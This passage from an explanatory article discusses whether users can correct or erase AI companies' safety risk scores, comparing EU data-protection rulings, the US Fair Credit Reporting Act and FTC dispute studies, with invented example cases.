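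The authorities nevertheless said that the right to correction covers the score itself as well as the data behind it. The Court of Justice addressed a related question in 2017, in the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see an exam he had failed. It held that an examiner's comments are personal data, but that a candidate can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers, because they accurately show what he knew on the day. A candidate could demand a correction if somebody had mixed up two candidates' papers, or if the comments didn't properly record the examiner's assessment.

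A user's chances therefore depend on what went wrong. The cases below are invented, and the last column is a judgement of how strong the user's claim would be.

| What the record contains | What the user can show | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Under 18", for a teacher of 34 | A passport | Very good |
| Daniel's flatmate's pills, recorded as his | The original chat | Good, while the text exists |
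| A plan to poison a relative, taken from Ruth's novel | The chat, and perhaps the manuscript | Fairly good, though the company may doubt her |
| A 20% risk calculated from true facts | Nothing about her alone | Poor |

In the last case, the user would have to contest the whole group's scores. If the company gives a thousand people a 20% risk and only ten misuse the assistant, the scores are too high on average, but no one can prove that from her own file. Only the company has the data to check this, and even it has to rely on its own findings of misuse. A right to have the data erased after a reasonable time would help the user more than a right to have it corrected, because she wouldn't have to prove that anything in it is false.

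The Court of Justice has limited how long SCHUFA may keep data. When German courts release a bankrupt person from remaining debts, they publish a notice in a public online register and remove it after six months. SCHUFA kept this information for three years. On the day of its scoring judgment, the Court ruled that a private agency may not keep such data longer than the public register does. No public register lists suspicious chatbot users, so the ruling sets no fixed limit for a safety score, but Anthropic would still have to show why it needs to keep one for seven years.

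### How American credit disputes work

American law handles disputed scores more practically. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that report on people to lenders, landlords and employers. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell her which agency supplied it. She can then dispute any entry for free, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything it finds wrong, incomplete or unverifiable. Nobody has to decide whether the score was "inaccurate", because agencies calculate a new one from the corrected report.

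Most negative entries must also disappear from reports after seven years. Bankruptcies can stay for ten years and criminal convictions indefinitely. For an unpaid debt, the period runs from the original missed payments, and selling the debt to a collector doesn't restart it. OpenAI's June 2026 rule for account checks was less protective in this respect, because new suspicious activity could extend its period.

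In a study published in 2013, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, tested how well credit report disputes work. Researchers helped about 1,000 randomly chosen people review their credit reports and dispute mistakes. A quarter found an error that might affect their score. Four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to a report, and about 5% of all participants had mistakes serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan.

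The 5% is much closer to a true error rate than Anthropic's 10.6%, because the researchers chose participants at random instead of waiting for complaints. The high success rate of disputes is less typical, since participants had an expert helping them and most people don't. In 2015 the Commission reported that, of 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded, nearly 70% still believed something in their report was wrong. Some were probably mistaken. But agencies pass most disputes back to the lender that supplied the entry, and if the lender's own records contain the same error, it will confirm the entry.

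The Act doesn't cover a company's records of its own dealings with a customer, so it doesn't apply to a safety score that Anthropic calculates and uses itself. It might apply if AI companies began selling reports on risky users to one another or to employers. California's privacy law is closer to the European approach. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company uses to build a profile, and residents can request corrections.

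An AI company could still adopt a rule that it must delete any entry nobody can verify. The rule would help Ruth most after the text of her chat is gone and only the score remains. She wouldn't have to prove that the poisoner was fictional, because the company would have to show what the score was based on, and it couldn't do that without the chat.
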